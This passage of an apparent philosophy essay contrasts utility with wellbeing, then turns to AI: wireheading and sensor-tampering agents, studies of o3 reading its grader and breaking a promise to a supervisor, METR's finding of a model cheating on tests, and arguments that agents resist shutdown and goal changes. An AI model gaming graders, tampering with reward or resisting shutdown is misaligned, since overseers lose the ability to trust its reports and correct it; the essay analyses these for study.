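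Heathwood's way of ranking lives does not help here, because it counts the desire for the stranger's cure along with all the others. He reports that philosophers have studied the problem in some depth but have not agreed on a solution. Maria's case shows how the main proposals differ. The first three rows of the table cover only her desire for the stranger's recovery and leave out her wish not to be miserable.

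| What counts towards wellbeing | A: he lives, she believes he died | B: he dies, she believes he lives |
|---|---|---|
| Every desire that comes true | Gain | Loss |
| Only desires about her own life | No difference | No difference |
| Only desires she knows have come true | No gain | No gain |
| Only how she feels | Loss | Gain |

Parfit's own proposal, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. Overvold had proposed a similar restriction so that self-sacrifice would be possible. He counts a desire only if it could not be fulfilled at a given time unless the agent existed then. The father's desire that his sons attend college doesn't count towards his own good, because they can attend whether or not he exists. Without that desire he would have chosen to live, so his death is a sacrifice. Unlike Overvold, Parfit allows that events after a person's death can fulfil a desire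 about her own life.

But these theories exclude too much. If someone's dearest wish tonight is that her team win, and it wins, Heathwood thinks that something has gone well for her, but the victory does not require her existence. The same is true of a parent's wish for a child's success. Overvold's test also depends heavily on fine distinctions. Maria's desire that *she* save the stranger counts, because she cannot save anyone without existing, while her desire that he be saved does not. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, called this restriction counterintuitive.

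Requiring awareness gives a better result for the sports fan who watches the match, and it explains why Parfit gains nothing from a cure he never hears about. But it also implies that a man who wants his friends' affection is not harmed by their secretly despising him until he finds out. Harsanyi would object that people want real love and success, and that even an undetectable illusion would not satisfy them. It is also unclear why a person who benefits from the world being as she wants it must know that it is. A natural answer is that the news pleases her, but then the pleasure seems to be what benefits her.

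Requiring that a person be aware that her desire is satisfied also does not fully answer Overvold's objection. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may watch him recover and so know that she got what she most wanted. If we still rank her possible lives by her preferences, she cannot have made a sacrifice.

Brandt eventually gave up the desire theory. One alternative is hedonism about wellbeing, on which only the last row of the table matters. Overvold objected that knowledge and achievement seem to benefit people too. The other main alternative is an objective list theory, on which certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. T. M. Scanlon holds such a view and argues that people want friends because they understand that friendship is good for them.

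Harsanyi replies with the example of Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An outsider might fairly say that Peter has misjudged his talents or his chances of finding a job. But if Peter doesn't want to be guided by a standard that ranks mathematics above history, Harsanyi sees no rational argument that he should have followed it. Harsanyi adds that Scanlon admits he cannot explain what makes the items on his list good. Someone who gives up the desire theory therefore has to explain how something can be good for a person who doesn't care about it, or accept that a well-maintained illusion is as good as the truth.

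Maria prefers A to B whichever proposal is right. The stranger's survival in A benefits her only if the proposal in the first row of the table is right. Someone who accepts that proposal can still follow Heathwood and deny that the life Maria prefers is always better for her.

### Counting the same person twice

Treating utility as wellbeing has practical consequences when economists add up the effects of a policy on different people. Suppose that Tom, person 1, cares only about his own wellbeing, while Maria, person 2, also cares about Tom's:

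u₁ = w₁
u₂ = w₂ + 0.5w₁

Here *u* is utility and *w* is wellbeing. Maria's function has the same form as Edgeworth's P + λΠ, with λ = 0.5. Suppose also that we can measure both quantities in units that are comparable between the two people, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not guarantee. If a government gives Tom ten units of wellbeing, his utility rises by 10 and Maria's by 5, so total utility rises by 15. If it gives them to Maria instead, total utility rises by only 10.

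A government that maximised total utility would therefore give Tom 7 units rather than give Maria 10, because Tom's 7 units would count as 7 × 1.5 = 10.5. Total wellbeing would be lower, and Maria would lose her share because she is kind.

The functions come from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, who compares three states of a two-person society:

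| State | w₁ | w₂ | Total wellbeing | u₁ | u₂ | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

If only x and y are available, total wellbeing is higher in x and total utility is higher in y. Maria prefers x, which has a utility of 8 for her, to y, which has a utility of 5. Her concern for Tom is too weak to make her choose y, but including it in the total leads the government to choose y against her wishes. Her concern is still genuine, because she prefers z to x even though her own wellbeing is lower in z.

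Ng thinks the problem is that total utility counts Tom's wellbeing one and a half times and Maria's once. Ng argues that Tom's wellbeing shouldn't get extra weight just because Maria cares about him and he doesn't care about her, and gives the example of parents and children. Most parents care enough about their children that the state can leave family decisions to them. When parents are negligent, the law should make sure that a child's wellbeing counts as much as a parent's, but it has no reason to make it count for more.

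Harsanyi's work can be used to support both sides. He insists that altruistic desires are real and defines a person's utility by all her informed preferences. He also thinks it would be morally unacceptable to replace her values with ours when we define her interests. If we add up utilities in this sense, we count Maria's concern for Tom. But Ng reports that in 1995 Harsanyi proposed excluding all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get, from decisions about social welfare.

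Ng thinks that this proposal excludes too much. He distinguishes *minding*, when another person's fate affects how one feels, from *concerning*, when it affects only what one prefers, and he would include only minding in the total. This is close to Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. Suppose two people, otherwise alike, draw lots to decide which of them must die, and only one has a loving family. Most people would hope that she survives, because her death would cause more suffering. Her relatives' grief is part of their own wellbeing, so counting it does not count her wellbeing twice.

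Some economists told Ng that no one gives up their own happiness for the sake of others, because someone who chooses another person's good must be happier for it. He replies with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. One sends you to a paradise worth 1,000 trillion units of happiness and everyone else to hell. The other sends you to a paradise worth 999 trillion and everyone else somewhere pleasant. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt cannot reduce your happiness. Ng would press the second button without hesitation and expects most people to do the same. He offers no data, so this is only another conceivable case, like the soldier's.

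The best argument for counting people's concern for others is that ignoring it can lead a government to override the preferences of everyone involved. Suppose it can give a father and his daughter 6 units of wellbeing each, or give the daughter 11 and the father nothing. The daughter prefers the second option. So does her father, because he cares twice as much about her wellbeing as about his own (he values the first option at 6 + 2 × 6 = 18 and the second at 2 × 11 = 22). Total wellbeing is higher under the first option, 12 to 11, but it seems officious to impose that option when both of them prefer the second.

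This is a good reason to let people give away what is theirs, but we can respect the father's wishes without pretending that he gains 22 units of wellbeing when he gets nothing. Ng himself accepts that governments should usually follow people's preferences in practice, because ignoring them has bad side effects. Following Broome's advice to use "utility" only for preferences would at least make clear which quantity a government is adding up.

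### An agent that wants only paperclips

People usually want many of the things that are good for them, so it is easy to confuse a ranking of outcomes by what someone wants with a ranking by what is good for that person. The two rankings are completely different for a machine that ranks outcomes solely by how many paperclips they contain, a standard example in writing on artificial intelligence. Suppose the machine could make 3,000 more paperclips before it wears out, but its body contains enough steel for 5,000. It will then prefer that someone melt it down for paperclips.

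This ranking is all anyone needs to predict what the machine will do or to bargain with it. To decide whether melting is good for the machine, we need a theory of wellbeing. On the simplest desire theory, the machine benefits from its own destruction if it has desires. A hedonist will say that nothing is good or bad for the machine unless it can feel. It makes little sense to call the machine selfish or altruistic, since it does not want the paperclips for its own benefit or for anyone else's.

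Ng uses a similar example against preference theories. He imagines future computers that have preferences but no feelings, and he thinks their preferences clearly would not count morally.

### Whether wellbeing requires feeling

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing machines may have wellbeing even if they are not phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be them. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a large language model (a neural network that produces text) with a written record of goals, observations and plans. In one experiment, researchers placed a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville and gave one of them the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

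On a widely held account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the party planner meets this condition. If they are right, and wellbeing is the satisfaction of desires, a successful party is good for the planner. They acknowledge that the argument fails on some other accounts of desire, such as the view that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. One could also doubt that a sentence in a file is a desire, even if a language model uses it to generate the next plan.

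*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more cautious, concluding only that the technology already exists to build *key properties* of systems with wellbeing.

Most of the dispute is about consciousness. Eden Lin pointed out that, on a desire theory, a conscious person can become better off without feeling any different, as Parfit would when the stranger recovers. Lin asked why a being that feels nothing could not become better off in the same way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini turn this into a principle: a being can have wellbeing if and only if it can possess at least one of the things that wellbeing consists in. They then imagine a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences, and add either a constant experience of a blank white field or a constant mild pleasure. They judge that neither addition would determine whether satisfying the being's desires benefits it.

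The philosopher Walter Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that a blank white field is the wrong sort of experience, because what matters is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The constant pleasure seems irrelevant to the being's desires because nothing connects them. If a future machine wanted to help us and felt satisfaction when it succeeded, we would judge its success to be good for it.

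Veit also rejects the principle linking wellbeing to its ingredients, because health may be part of a good life but a healthy plant does not have wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can agree about plants, since they tie wellbeing to mental states, and they could leave health off their list of ingredients. They raise a harder problem for Veit with sleep, because on a desire theory a person can become better off while unconscious. Veit answers that wellbeing requires only the *capacity* for experience. He therefore accepts that a copied human whom scientists keep frozen and kill before she ever wakes would be a subject of wellbeing, with a level of zero.

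In Veit's last example, a person has an unconscious desire that they have never felt and never will, and it comes true. Veit thinks that this does nothing for the person. Many people will agree, but their judgement counts against the simple desire theory as much as against wellbeing in machines. Someone who thinks that Maria gains from the stranger's recovery in A, where she feels only grief, already accepts that a benefit need not be felt, and will need a special reason to deny that the party planner benefits too. If a benefit must affect how the subject feels, a machine without feelings can have no wellbeing, however well things turn out by its own ranking.

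In another paper titled *AI Wellbeing* (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety have since tried to measure what they call functional wellbeing. They report that language models consistently behave as though some things were good for them and others bad, and they say that the models are not necessarily conscious. This behavioural evidence cannot settle the disagreement between Veit and his opponents about whether anything could be good for a system that behaved in exactly this way but felt nothing.

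## Reward signals and objective functions in artificial agents

The paperclip example stipulates the machine's goal, but engineers can't do that for a real system. They decide what counts as success, devise a signal to track it, and train the system on that signal. They then have to find out what the system pursues.

Take a program that learns chess by reinforcement learning. After each game, a sensor reads the board and the training process produces a number, the reward, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The process then adjusts the program to make it more likely to repeat what led to high rewards. People who discuss such systems often run four things together:

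- The designer's measure of success is the result the designer is after, in this case games that the program wins by legal moves.
- The reward is the number that the training process computes from the sensor's reading.
- The trained program's goal is whatever result it steers towards. This may be winning, a high reading, or something that merely accompanied winning during training.
- The program's feelings, if it has any, are its pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

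An "objective function" is the function that designers build or train an agent to maximise. The term does not specify whether a writer means the designers' measure of success, the agent's reward or the agent's goal, and these can easily differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right whether or not that led to the coin. Its reward matched the designers' measure of success, but its goal matched neither.

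### Two agents and one sensor

Suppose for the moment that an agent pursues exactly the function its designer writes down. The designer still has to choose what the function is about. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define two idealised agents that differ only in this respect. The reward agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected reward,

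Σ P(r | a) · r,

where P(r | a) is the probability of observing reward *r* after action *a*. The state agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility,

Σ P(s | a) · u(s),

where *s* is a state of the world and *u* assigns each state a number.

Suppose each agent now plays chess. If it plays well, it wins with probability 0.6, and the sensor reports the result correctly. If it spends its time altering the sensor instead, it never wins, but the sensor reports a win with probability 0.99. The state agent's function assigns 1 to a won board and 0 to any other.

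| Action | Chance that the sensor reports a win | Chance of winning | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alter the sensor | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

The reward agent alters the sensor, while the state agent plays the game. They have the same beliefs and make no mistakes in their calculations. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow an agent to rank outcomes by sensor readings as well as by board positions, so neither agent is irrational, and the reward agent has a utility function in the same sense as the state agent.

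If altering the sensor worked only half the time, the reward agent would also play, and nobody watching the games could tell the two agents apart. A designer who tests a program only while its sensor is secure therefore can't find out which kind of agent it is.

Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people deciding whether to enter Nozick's experience machine, which the reward agent would enter and the state agent would not. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because people in the machine believe that they are writing a novel, whereas the reward agent can alter its sensor knowing that it has lost the game. It needs no false belief because it ranks outcomes only by the sensor's reading, whatever the state of the board.

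The state agent's choice resembles Maria's. She prefers A, where the stranger lives but she believes he died, to B, where he dies but she believes he lives. She judges both outcomes by what she knows when she chooses, and her later beliefs do not change the fact that he lives only in A. The state agent also uses its current model of the world to evaluate tampering, and that model predicts that the game would be lost and the report false.

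### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own observations if they could. They modelled their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. No real computer could run AIXI. They then placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another.

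Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. If it tries to use the box, its expected reward is at least *p*. If it doesn't, its expected reward is at most p·r̄ + (1 − p)·1, on the generous assumption that honest action would earn the maximum in a world without a box. Using the box is certainly better once

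p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.6 from honest action will therefore use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists.

Replacing reward with a goal does not help if the designer defines the goal by what the agent observes. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of reaching the goal halves with each step the agent takes. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal without the box, but the box could display observations that count as success in four. The agent will use the box if the probability that this will work exceeds 2⁴/2¹⁰, or 1 in 64. An agent that earns utility by predicting its next observation also uses the box, to show itself something easy to predict.

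They also describe an agent that seeks knowledge by ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. They expect it to leave the box alone most of the time, because it would learn very little from observations it had programmed itself. This agent's utility also depends on its observations, so such dependence doesn't always lead to tampering. An agent has a motive to tamper only if it can produce high-scoring observations more easily than the world can.

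Ring and Orseau do not prove most of their results rigorously, so they call them "statements" supported by "arguments". They also assume conditions that few real systems meet: the agent has complete control over its inputs, has explored enough to be confident that the delusion box exists, and cannot be destroyed while it ignores the world.

They compare the reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour to drug use, but point out that this agent can still reason and keeps its knowledge of the world, because it has to falsify only the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations, which blinds them to the world.

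### Utility computed from a model of the world

Tampering of this kind is called "wireheading", after rats that neglected food to activate a wire running into their brains. James Olds and Peter Milner reported the original experiments in 1954. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed to prevent wireheading by computing utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then assigns utility to what the model represents.

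Hibbard got the idea from how he thinks about his dogs. He can neither see nor hear them, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his picture of the house, not on what he is observing at the time. If he wants the dogs to be well, he has a reason to keep that picture accurate and avoid anything that would distort it.

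He then constructed a small formal example with three on-off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the hidden variable, and 0 otherwise. The variables follow a fixed rule, except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can also overwrite both of its observations.

An agent that has learned this rule can work out the hidden variable from the other two as long as it keeps observing them. If it overwrites its observations, it can still extrapolate from the last true ones, but with every step the variables are more likely to have departed from the expected sequence. The agent's model therefore predicts that overwriting will make its guesses worse and reduce its utility. Hibbard proves that this agent will not overwrite its observations.

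Hibbard's result does not contradict Ring and Orseau, because their agents' utilities depend on observations alone. Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from two examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids delusion. He also acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need its observations, and so would not care whether they were true.

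The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing it in terms of a description that the agent later matches to something in the model. For example, the function might assign 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must then find what corresponds to John Smith and to his health in its model. If it finds nothing, it fails or keeps searching. It can also match the description to the wrong thing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He does this because his model is wrong, not because he wants to deceive himself.

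### Learning the function from rewards

Everitt and Hutter agree that an agent with a suitable utility function has no reason to tamper with its reward, but they explain that designers use rewards anyway because such a function is hard to specify. A programmer can define a won position in chess, but nobody knows how to define "make humans happy" with the same precision. The function must also take the agent's representation of the world as input. If that representation is a neural network that the designers cannot interpret, they don't know which part of it corresponds to a happy person, or even to a chessboard. A designer who uses rewards can avoid both problems by giving the agent a higher number when the result is better.

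One might try to combine the two approaches by having the agent treat each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, the one its human judge has in mind. In its simplest form this fails, as an example from Everitt and Hutter shows. The agent thinks it 2/3 likely that the judge assigns a loss −1, and 1/3 likely that the judge assigns it 1. It can either lose or reach a neutral position, to which the judge assigns 0 on both hypotheses. The expected utility of losing is

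2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

so the agent should take the neutral position. But suppose it loses on purpose and also fixes its sensor to read 1. It will then observe a reward of 1 for a loss and conclude that the judge wanted it to lose. By the utility function it will then believe in, the result is worth 1. An agent that evaluates plans by its future beliefs about the judge will therefore lose and tamper. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always ranks its actions exactly as the reward agent does.

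Their remedy restricts which actions the agent may take. For each state an action might lead to, the agent predicts the reward it will observe and, from its current beliefs about what the judge wants, the reward the judge would give. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. In the example, the agent is certain that it will observe 1 if it loses and rigs the sensor, but thinks it only 1/3 likely that the judge would give 1, so this action is forbidden. The agent can still learn from what it observes. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, I should not conclude that there is milk in the fridge because I decided to look, but I should once I see the milk.

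They prove that, under this restriction, the agent values each action by its expected utility given its current beliefs about the judge, so losing is worth −1/3. In a small simulation, an unrestricted reward agent always moved to a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum, while the restricted agent could usually choose only states with a working sensor. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is intact. How best to build an agent with this property remains an open question.

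### Whether training on reward makes reward the goal

These results concern agents that maximise a given function by definition. Reinforcement learning as engineers practise it does not insert a function into a system as its goal. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods for training neural networks, the network takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability π(a | s). The training process then changes the network's parameters, θ, by

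Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward that followed and α is a small constant. The last factor, a gradient, gives the change in the parameters that would make the same action more likely in that situation. R determines how large the change is, and a negative R reverses it. The network need not receive R as an input or contain any representation of it.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concludes that we should not expect a system trained by reinforcement learning to want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In his view, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and does not specify what the agent should value.

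Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself. Turner asks why it should. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a desire for that.

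Turner argues that training selects for seeking anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for seeking reward itself. This is a reply to the common objection that training selects systems that receive a lot of reward, and so must select systems that want it. If the robot's bin is the only red object in the room, training also favours robots that seek red objects. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but did not produce animals that make this their aim. Piccinini and Schulz's account of how people learn altruism relies on the same distinction between what shapes an agent and what the agent aims at.

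Turner limits his claim to a family of training methods that includes REINFORCE, and he accepts that AIXI maximises reward by construction. Mathematicians have proved that some other methods eventually produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner answers that these proofs assume that a system explores far more widely than any real one could. If they applied to people, he says, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would eventually cross the world to take it. However, the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad.

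Turner also described how reward could become a goal. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward may strengthen that thought along with the others, and repeated experiences like this could make her care more about reward itself. This possibility is more serious for language models than for the robot, because they learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, and some of that text is about rewards, tests and graders. Language models may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how this earlier learning would affect his argument.

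The argument shows that we cannot infer a system's goals from the fact that engineers trained it with rewards. Researchers have to test a particular system to find out whether it pursues reward.

### Evidence from recent language models

Language models often exploit flaws in how programs or people grade them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes, including one that let models tamper with their reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that some versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its training frequently searched for and read the program that graded them.

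This behaviour does not show that a model wants reward. The model may have learned a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, and apply it without representing the grader. Models' written reasoning is also ambiguous. OpenAI quotes one model that wrote of wanting to "maximize final reward" but used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. It may have meant the number used in training or just doing well.

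Højmark and his colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated a false claim about the grader as true. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used this training instead of simply telling the model what the grader rewards because a capable model may suspect a test and act accordingly.

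The design depended on a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants. A model that had learned only that the grader rewards some behaviour might have inferred that everyone else wants it too, and adopted it to please them.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but it can't complete its task without the tool. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each of two versions of o3 broke the promise.

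| Version of o3 | Copy that learned the grader rewards completion | Copy that learned the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model aimed to please. They also applied it to a model that another group had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On a neutral question of programming style, the difference in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model trained to cheat changed much less.

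*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, also describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number. Stray data beside the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

These findings are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks a grader rewards, even when it thinks its developers want something else. They count against reading Turner as having shown that trained systems will ignore reward. However, the versions of o3 had not received safety training, and most of the tests involved programming. The researchers expect that a model may pursue a grader's approval in some settings but not others. They also cannot rule out that some unnoticed difference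 between the sets of documents favoured the grader.

The method's inventors say that it also does not distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. A pupil who writes essays to suit an examiner may care about marks for their own sake, or may want a place at university. Similarly, a model may pursue a grader's approval as an end in itself, or because it expects developers to change it if the grader disapproves. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that a desire for reward is only one of several similar motives, and that the others are at least as plausible. To identify a final goal, researchers would need to remove the other benefits one at a time, as Batson did with his student volunteers. They could offer the model a high reward that would have no effect on its future and that it could get only by leaving the task undone.

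### A score that depends on the treatment of cheating

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how far a score can differ from what the designer counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

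METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

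| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. But all three calculations used the same model behaviour, so the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours comes entirely from what the evaluators counted as success. An engineer who used the most lenient rule to compute rewards would be training the model to cheat, even if the instructions clearly forbade it.

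The figures do not show that a high score was the model's final goal. The model may have treated passing the tests as the task, repeated tricks that had worked in training, or pursued a good result as a means to another goal. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, some of the cheating may reflect how the model interpreted its instructions.

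### Whether reward is a machine's pleasure

The word "reward" suggests something the system enjoys. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement-learning agent is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian", someone who judges every act by how much pleasure it produces. Both look for the action with the best consequences, and both need a signal of which consequences are good, which is pleasure or pain for the utilitarian and reward for the agent. Roff uses the comparison to argue that familiar problems with utilitarianism, such as its pursuit of one quantity to the detriment of everything else, will reappear in machines.

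Comparing a reinforcement-learning agent to a utilitarian illuminates how each chooses, but a utilitarian adds up everyone's pleasure, while the agent maximises its own reward signal. If reward were pleasure, the agent would be closer to an egoist. We could then restate the three-step argument to say that the agent maximises its reward, reward is its pleasure, and the agent therefore seeks only its own pleasure. Turner gives good reasons to doubt that trained systems in general maximise reward. Even for an idealised agent that does, the premise that reward is pleasure needs support.

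One reason to doubt that reward is pleasure is that reward has no natural zero. The designer of the chess agent could replace rewards of 1 and 0 with 0 and −1. The expected reward would fall from 0.6 to −0.4 for playing well and from 0.99 to −0.01 for altering the sensor, so the agent would make the same choice. Pleasure does have a natural zero. Anyone who equates the two must therefore say that subtracting 1 from every reward turns an agent that sometimes feels pleasure and never pain into one that sometimes feels pain and never pleasure, without changing anything it does.

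In REINFORCE, the reward is a number in the training program, which uses it to change the network after the network has acted. When training ends, the program can stop computing rewards, and the network will keep acting as before. If the reward were the network's pleasure, the network would feel no pleasure after training, even while doing exactly what was rewarded during it.

Pleasure might correspond to some other quantity in the learning process, such as the difference between the reward a system receives and the reward it expected. Turner does not think the two are the same thing in the brain, though he admits he does not know how they are related. Berridge's experiments are another reason for caution, because if wanting and liking can separate in a rat, a signal that makes an animal pursue something more may not make the animal enjoy it more. The rats that gave wireheading its name may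 have liked the current less than their efforts to get it suggest.

None of this proves that artificial systems feel nothing. Someone might build a machine in which high rewards cause pleasant experiences, and people already disagree about whether a machine without feelings could have wellbeing. But evidence of pleasure would have to come from how the system works and behaves, not from the name of a variable in its training program. The chess agent that alters its sensor ranks outcomes by the sensor's reading, much as the paperclip machine ranks them by the number of paperclips. Without evidence of pleasure, we have no reason to call the chess agent a pleasure-seeker, or even self-interested.

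### What a specification has to state

A designer's instruction to "maximise success at chess" leaves open what the agent's function is about. The table lists four ways to make the instruction precise. In each case, the agent pursues the stated objective perfectly and can do anything physically possible.

| Objective | What it ranges over | Unwanted way to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports a win | The agent's inputs | Alter the sensor |
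| The agent believes that it has won | The agent's later beliefs | Alter the sensor and forget having done so |
| The board shows a won position | The board | Move the pieces while nobody is looking |
| The agent reaches a won position by legal moves | The board and the sequence of moves | Bribe the opponent to play badly |

Defining the utility function over the state of the board removes the agent's motive to alter the sensor, but not every motive to cheat. The designer has to include whatever else matters about how the agent wins. In Sen's terms, the function has to evaluate comprehensive outcomes, which include the process, rather than just culmination outcomes.

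A utility function over states of the world can still lead an agent to tamper with its sensor, because the sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter point out that such a function can assign 1 to every state in which the sensor reads 1. An agent that maximises this function will tamper just as the reward agent does. To exclude tampering, they require the function to give the same value to any two states that differ only in what has happened to the agent's sensor.

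This requirement suggests testing any objective function by changing only what the agent observes and checking whether the function's value changes. The sensor-based chess objective fails because its value changes from 0 to 1 when the sensor reports a lost game as a win. An objective that depends only on the board passes because a lost game is worth 0 whatever the sensor reports.

A function that fails the check may still be the right one. If the designer of a security robot wants it to keep its camera lens clean, the function should depend on the state of the camera. Maria's utility function also fails the check. The stranger dies in both B and C, but she assigns 0.3 to B and 0 to C because in B she doesn't know he died. Still, she assigns 1 to A, so she will give up her peace of mind to save him. A designer who wants an agent to care about both its inputs and the world has to specify how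 much of one it should give up for the other, as Maria does with her numbers.

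## Self-preservation as a means and as an end

An agent whose objective function mentions only a forest or a chessboard can still protect itself, because it usually has to be running to achieve anything. Someone could therefore object that separating utility from self-interest makes no practical difference, because the agent will look after itself first, and so act selfishly, whatever its utility function ranks.

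### The argument that any goal leads to self-preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot will resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers take special precautions. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he supposes that the robot's utility function counts only games won against good players. The robot will win no more games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent this. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, since its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. *The Off-Switch Game* makes the same point about rational agents in general. They have a reason to preserve themselves even without a built-in survival instinct, because an agent that no longer exists cannot achieve its objective.

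The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a general form. With the assumptions written out, the version that Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, presents is roughly this:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. In many situations, it can do more for that goal if it is still operating.
3. It understands this and chooses its actions by how well they serve the goal.
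4. So, in those situations, it has an instrumental reason to keep operating.

Bostrom calls survival a convergent instrumental value because the first premise fits a very wide range of goals. He makes a similar argument for goal preservation, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Omohundro's robot would resist a programmer who wanted it to care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an urge, and nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return even though doing so helps with most of their other plans.

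None of the premises requires the agent to care about itself. Bostrom observes that humans seem to value their survival partly for its own sake, but that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that people might instead deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself, perhaps just because they want a more human-like companion.

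The argument therefore supports a prediction about what agents will do, whereas selfishness depends on what they want for its own sake. A mother who gives up smoking so that she can see her children grow up is protecting herself for their benefit. This distinction does not make the roboticist safer, because a robot that kills him for the sake of chess is as dangerous as one that kills him to ensure its own survival.

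### Whether agents will act on the reason

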